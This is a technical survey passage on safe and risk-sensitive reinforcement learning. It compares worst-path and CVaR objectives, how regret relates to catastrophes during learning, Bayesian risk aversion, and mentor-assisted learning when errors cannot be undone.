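With six states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 240 samples for each state-action pair, or 2,900 in total. If p_min is 0.0001, the total rises to 2.9 million. The designer needs to know p_min, or a lower bound on it, to choose N.

The learner needs on the order of SA/p_min samples in total, up to a logarithmic factor. Once every possible next state has appeared, the estimated minimum at each transition is exact, so the total doesn't depend on how close to the best policy the learner has to get. It doesn't depend on the effective horizon D either. Deng and colleagues' general bound for iterated CVaR is SAD⁴/(α²ε²). At D = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is a million samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms, while 1/p_min is 10 if p_min is also 0.1. The simulator removes the factor v(s,a), but it doesn't make rare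 outcomes more frequent.

Deng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order SA/p_min. The learner has to choose between an action that always leads to a rewarding state and one that fails with probability p_min. If it sees no failure in N tries, it can only guess. The printed transition rule swaps the probabilities of success and failure, but the calculation after it uses the correct probabilities. Only one state in this problem has a choice that matters, and the factor SA comes from sampling every state and action equally often. A problem with a similar choice in every state should give the same factor for learners that distribute their samples differently.

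### Is it reasonable to ignore probabilities?

The main objection to the worst-path objective is that it accounts only for whether a catastrophe is possible, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose two policies return 0 if a catastrophe occurs and 10 otherwise, and the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion under the first policy and one in two under the second. Both have a worst return of 0, so an agent with this objective has no reason to prefer the first, and switching to the second adds no regret. The agent would also give up either policy for a certain return of 0.01. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is almost 10 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

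*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". In many real problems, it may not guide the agent, because if every policy has some path to the same worst return, every policy is optimal under this criterion. For example, a car on a public road can always be hit by another vehicle, whatever its driver does.

MaxWP would choose sensibly between the two policies for a long time. The second policy would soon fail, and MaxWP would then follow the first until that failed too, which would take a billion episodes on average. But it would favor the first policy only because the rare catastrophe hadn't happened yet. If the environment were fully known, MaxWP would rank the two policies equally.

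The score also depends on which events the designer treats as impossible rather than unlikely. If the designer rounds a probability of one in a trillion down to zero, a policy's worst return may jump from 0 to 10. A model that gives every transition at least a tiny probability can lower the worst return instead, and can make every policy look equally bad.

The objective is easier to defend when any possible failure is unacceptable and at least one policy avoids failure. Du and colleagues mention clinical treatment planning, where the worst case can be disastrous. If one treatment plan can never lead to a fatal drug interaction and another can, a worst-path agent chooses the first, even if the second is much better for most patients. It doesn't need an estimate of how often the interaction occurs, which may be hard to get for a rare event. Rare failures also matter more when a system runs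 very often. A failure with a probability of one in a million per episode is almost certain to happen at least once in ten million episodes.

This defence doesn't help when no policy is completely safe. A designer could then use a second criterion, such as the probability of failure, to choose among policies with the same worst return. García and Fernández's (2015) survey of safe reinforcement learning describes methods that include the probability of visiting error states in the objective. Either approach would favour the one-in-a-billion policy over the one-in-two policy, but the learner would again have to estimate how likely each failure is.

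## Does low regret mean few catastrophes during learning?

Wang and colleagues say that an algorithm with low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". They contrast this with the easier task of finding a single policy with a high CVaR, which Keramati and colleagues studied. Whether the claim is right depends on whether "safe" refers to the risk of the final policy, the risk of each policy played during learning, or the number of catastrophes. Regret measures the risk of each policy played relative to the best one, so a learner can have no regret and still have thousands of catastrophes.

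### Regret and the number of catastrophes

Static and iterated CVaR agree in a problem with one random transition. Suppose that in such a problem, with α = 0.01, the learner chooses between a certain return of 0.5 and a gamble that returns 0 (a catastrophe) with probability p and 1 otherwise. The gamble's CVaR is 1 − p/α, or 0 if p is above α.

If p = 0.004, the gamble scores 0.6 and is the right choice. A learner that takes it in each of a million episodes has no regret but about 4,000 catastrophes. If p = 0.01, the gamble scores 0, so each play adds 0.5 to the regret. A learner with a total regret of 10,000 has then taken the gamble 20,000 times and had about 200 catastrophes, one-twentieth as many as the learner with no regret.

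| Failure probability p | Score of the gamble | Regret per play | Plays before regret reaches 10,000 | Expected catastrophes in those plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.6 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.0051 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 5,100 |
| 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Catastrophes that the best policy also risks add nothing to regret. Regret also stops rising with a gamble's probability of failure p once p reaches α, because the score is already at its minimum. If α is at most 0.01, for example, a gamble that fails one time in ten adds no more regret than one that fails one time in a hundred.

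These totals are realistic for a good algorithm. Bernstein-UCB, which Wang and colleagues designed for problems with a single decision, has the best possible regret rate. Suppose it runs for a million episodes with its allowed chance of failure set to 5%, and the frequencies it observes match the true probabilities. If p = 0.01, its bonuses lead it to take the gamble about 16,800 times, which causes about 168 catastrophes and a regret of 8,400. If p = 0.004, it takes the certain return about 147,000 times before settling on the gamble. All of its regret, 14,700, comes from these safe choices, which prevent about 590 catastrophes.

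Low regret limits how often catastrophes happen in the long run. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe returns 0. A policy with a static CVaR of J above 0 then has at most an α(1 − J) probability of catastrophe, because a larger probability would push its CVaR below J. As the average regret shrinks, the policies' CVaRs approach the best value J*, so the long-run share of episodes that end in catastrophe is at most α(1 − J*). With J* = 0.6 and α = 0.01, this is 0.4%, the rate of the gamble with p = 0.004. For iterated CVaR, if all reward arrives at the last step, the limit is slightly higher, at 1 − J*^α, or 0.51%. A policy comes close to that limit when it spreads its risk evenly over many steps, as in the drone example.

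A low average regret also doesn't rule out an unusually bad run of learning. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* bounds the CVaR of the total regret over K episodes, for the least favourable probability distribution over environments. With a constant number of states, its upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with the horizon, the number of actions and K, and differ by a logarithmic factor in the risk level. But regret is measured relative to the best policy, so these bounds don't count the risks that the best policy itself takes.

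### Why a more risk-averse learner can explore more

An optimistic learner gives the largest exploration bonus to the actions it has tried least, whether those actions are harmless or deadly.

The bonus also grows with risk aversion, as Xu and colleagues note about OCE-VI, their algorithm for nested risk measures. For CVaR, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bonus ten times larger, and bringing it back to its earlier size takes a hundred times as much data.

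The effect on catastrophes can be large. Suppose the gamble now fails nine times out of ten and OCE-VI plays a million episodes, again with a 5% allowed chance of failure and with observed frequencies that match the true ones. The certain return of 0.5 is then the better choice at every α in the table.

| Risk level α | Times the learner takes the gamble | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 210 |
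| 0.1 | 12,400 | 11,100 |
| 0.01 | 260,000 | 234,000 |

At α = 0.01, the most risk-averse of these learners has about a thousand times as many catastrophes as the risk-neutral one.

Much of this exploration is unnecessary. After nine failures in ten tries, the failure rate is almost certainly above 1%, so a learner with α = 0.01 already has enough evidence to drop the gamble. OCE-VI keeps trying the gamble because its bonus allows for the most noise the data could contain. Bernstein-UCB, with its tighter bonus for static CVaR, would stop after about 16,800 tries, still far more than it needs. Xu and colleagues leave designing tighter bonuses for nested measures as an open problem. Their remark therefore describes the algorithm, and risk aversion itself need not cause this much exploration. However, the lower bounds show that risk aversion does make extra exploration unavoidable when two actions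 have nearly the same score.

Iterated CVaR also gives the learner an incentive to seek out rare, dangerous states. Du and colleagues describe their bonuses as a way to "allocate more attention on rare but potentially dangerous states". The learner can learn about these states only by entering them and trying the actions there.

Regret can fall sharply while the average number of catastrophes stays the same. Here, the drill that leads directly to the last of three warnings cuts the regret from about 25,000 to 25. But the learner still needs to try continuing 50 times, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each time, so it has five catastrophes on average with or without the drill, though they happen sooner with it.

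MaxWP, the algorithm for the worst-path objective, also has to encounter bad outcomes before it avoids them. But if at least one policy can never cause a catastrophe, MaxWP's design limits the total number of catastrophes, which a regret bound for CVaR does not do. MaxWP's estimates are never too low, so it always chooses a plan with no catastrophe among the transitions it has already observed. A catastrophe can then happen only in an episode with a new transition. There are at most S²A different transitions, so at most S²A catastrophes can happen, however many episodes the learner plays.

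In the exit example, with six states and two actions, this limit is 72, and MaxWP has only one catastrophe. ICVaR-RM's estimates for both actions stay at their cap for all 10,000 episodes, so it could have about 100 catastrophes if it breaks ties in favour of continuing. The limit for MaxWP no longer applies if every policy carries some risk of catastrophe.

### Training in simulation

If the episodes take place in a simulator, a catastrophe only wastes some computing time before the learner starts again. The policy used outside the simulator is what matters, and a low-regret algorithm can provide a good one. Wang and colleagues point out that if a designer picks one of the K played policies at random, its expected gap from the best policy is the regret divided by K.

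The reverse isn't true, which is the best argument for their claim. An algorithm that guarantees only a good final policy may play terrible ones until then. In the example with p = 0.1, it could take the gamble in 500,000 of a million episodes and have 50,000 catastrophes, while a regret of 10,000 allows 2,000. When learning happens in the real world, a guarantee about every policy played is much more useful than one about only the last.

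In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) accept that a designer could train an agent entirely in a controlled laboratory, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations after deployment, where machine learning models often behave unpredictably. They also object to the assumption behind episodic learning that the agent returns to the start after every episode. If a car kills someone, starting another trip doesn't undo the death.

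### Treating ignorance as risk

CVaR regret scores each policy by its risk in the true environment, so it doesn't penalise the learner for playing a policy whose risk is still unknown. Bayesian methods can penalise this, because they maintain a belief (a probability distribution over the environments the learner might be in) and update it as data arrive. The learner then faces uncertainty about which environment it is in (epistemic uncertainty) and about what will happen by chance in that environment (aleatoric uncertainty).

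Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the epistemic part at every step. With discount factor γ and the risk level written as in the rest of this account (theirs is 1 − α), the value of a policy that takes action a in state s is

V(s) = CVaR over θ of { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | θ] },

where θ is a possible environment drawn from the current belief. This is a nested CVaR, but unlike iterated CVaR it uses the ordinary mean over next states and takes the worst fraction only over environments.

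Wang and Zhou prove that, with N observations, this value is below the policy's true mean value by an average amount proportional to 1/√N. At α = 0.1, the underestimate at a single step is about 1.75γσ/√N, where σ depends on how much the value of the next state varies and on how much of the data comes from the current state. At α = 0.01, the 1.75 becomes 2.67. This penalty shrinks at the same rate as an exploration bonus, but it lowers the estimated value of poorly understood actions instead of raising it.

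The penalty disappears only for actions that the learner keeps trying. The theorem assumes that the data for each state under the given policy grow in proportion to N, but a cautious learner may never collect those data. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that always playing the policy with the best cautious value would explore too little. Their algorithm therefore draws 1/α environments (rounded up) at random from the belief and plans with the CVaR of that sample. The randomness sometimes makes an uncertain action look attractive. At α = 1, the algorithm draws a single environment, which is standard Thompson sampling.

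They couldn't prove a regret bound for this algorithm in problems with several states. The version with a proof adds an exploration bonus, and its regret grows like √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This regret is measured in mean return, so the theorem doesn't limit catastrophes either. In the simpler bandit setting, the proof needs no bonus but requires artificially widening the belief, and the bound contains a factor exponential in 1/α, which is about 140 trillion at α = 0.1.

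Their experiments suggest that caution helps most at the beginning. In one bandit problem, the learner with α = 0.1 had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds and the highest after 200,000. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. The best of four risk levels was α = 0.01 when the agent had a 10% chance of climbing out of a hole on each attempt, and α = 0.2 when it had an 80% chance. But the agent could always climb out eventually, and the experiment measured regret without counting falls, so it doesn't test how the method handles permanent damage.

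*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also counts only uncertainty about the environment as risk, but applies CVaR once. It calculates a policy's mean return in each possible environment, then averages those means over the worst fraction α of environments, weighted by the belief. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) replaces the tail average with a quantile of the belief. This formula can produce either caution or optimism, because a low quantile lowers the estimated value of an uncertain action and a high one raises it.

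Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, treat both ignorance of the environment and chance within it as risk. They add the history of observations to the state, which gives a Bayes-adaptive decision process, and apply static CVaR to the total return. They prove that this is the same as facing an adversary that can make bad environments, and bad transitions within each environment, more likely. The factors by which it raises these probabilities can't multiply to more than 1/α along any trajectory.

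For example, suppose the agent is 98% sure that a gamble never fails, but thinks there is a 2% chance that it fails half the time. The adversary can make the bad environment certain by multiplying its probability by 50, then make failure certain by doubling the failure rate. Together these multiply the probability of failure by 100, the most allowed at α = 0.01, so the gamble scores 0.

| What counts as risk (α = 0.01) | Score of this gamble | Score of a gamble with a known failure rate of 30% |
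|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the mean) | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Ignorance only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ignorance and chance | 0 | 0 |

An agent that treats only ignorance as risk would choose the second gamble over a certain return of 0.5, even though it knows the gamble has a 30% chance of failing. An agent using Rigter and colleagues' approach would reject both gambles.

This caution can prevent learning altogether. Suppose the agent chooses n times between the uncertain gamble and the certain return, and CVaR applies to the total. Always taking the certain return gives n/2. If the agent ever gambles, its first attempt fails with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the average total in those cases is at most (n − 1)/2. Those cases make up 1% of outcomes, so the CVaR can't exceed (n − 1)/2 either. The agent never tries the gamble, no matter how large n is, even though it is 98% sure that the gamble is harmless.

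The protection also depends on the initial belief. If the agent gives the bad environment a probability of only 0.1%, the gamble scores 0.95 and the agent takes it. Rigter and colleagues solve the problem approximately, with a tree search that samples possible futures. They report better results on two test problems than the alternatives they tried, but they don't give a regret bound. Their search tracks a changing risk level and lets the agent's action depend on it, as in the method of Chow and colleagues, so the error that Hau and colleagues found in 2023 can affect it too.

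### Learning when errors are permanent

Another line of research models permanent damage directly instead of using CVaR. It starts from a problem that no learner can solve by trial and error, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as a reset, prior knowledge or outside help.

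Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent can ask a mentor what to do. In each of T rounds, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is its chance of surviving all the rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut et al. require total regret to tend to 0 as T grows, which is much stricter than requiring the average regret per round to do so. If the risk in each round is 1/√T, the average risk tends to 0, but over a million rounds the agent faces a risk of 0.001 in each one, and a catastrophe is almost certain.

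They first prove that a mentor isn't enough. Suppose the situations fall into 10,000 groups, the safe action varies from group to group, and advice about one group gives no information about the others. A wrong action adds an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks about few of the groups must guess in the rest, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of surviving a million rounds is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million, although the mentor is never at risk.

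The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The agent follows what it has learned when the current situation is close to one where the mentor recommended the same action, and otherwise asks the mentor. It can learn without seeing a catastrophe because all its information comes from the mentor.

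The total regret and the number of questions both depend strongly on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T rounds, the total regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by about 0.01, and it asks 100,000 questions. With ten features, the excess is about 0.5, and it asks 720,000 questions.

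The 2025 paper extends this approach to an agent that must also collect reward, in an environment that never resets. The paper compares the total rewards that the agent and the mentor earn when run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent loses almost all the reward available, even if it acts perfectly from then on. Some earlier definitions of regret measure the agent's performance only in the states it visits, so an agent in Hell can look optimal.

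Without resets, low regret limits early catastrophes. With one feature and a million steps, the regret bound is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000. If the mentor earns 1 at every step and a catastrophe reduces all later rewards to 0, an agent that causes a catastrophe in the first half loses at least 500,000 in reward. The probability of such a catastrophe is therefore at most about 6%, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In an episodic problem, however, the agent loses at most one episode's reward to a catastrophe.

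Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and it has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs. With ten features, the bounds on both regret and the number of questions rise to about 530,000 over a million steps.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor. In each round, the agent can follow an existing policy or abstain, which is always safe and gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The agent starts with the information that the policy works well on familiar inputs and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If L = 2, the loss at distance 3 from a familiar input is therefore less than 6. The agent follows the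 policy only within a trusted region, whose size limits the loss from a mistake, and only where the data don't already show that following it is harmful.

When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret provably tends to 0, at a rate that worsens exponentially with the number of features. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar case is infinite, there is a reward function that gives infinite expected regret to any algorithm that always acts in the first round, as an optimistic one would. When every input is far from the familiar case, even a cautious agent can't find out safely whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to 0.
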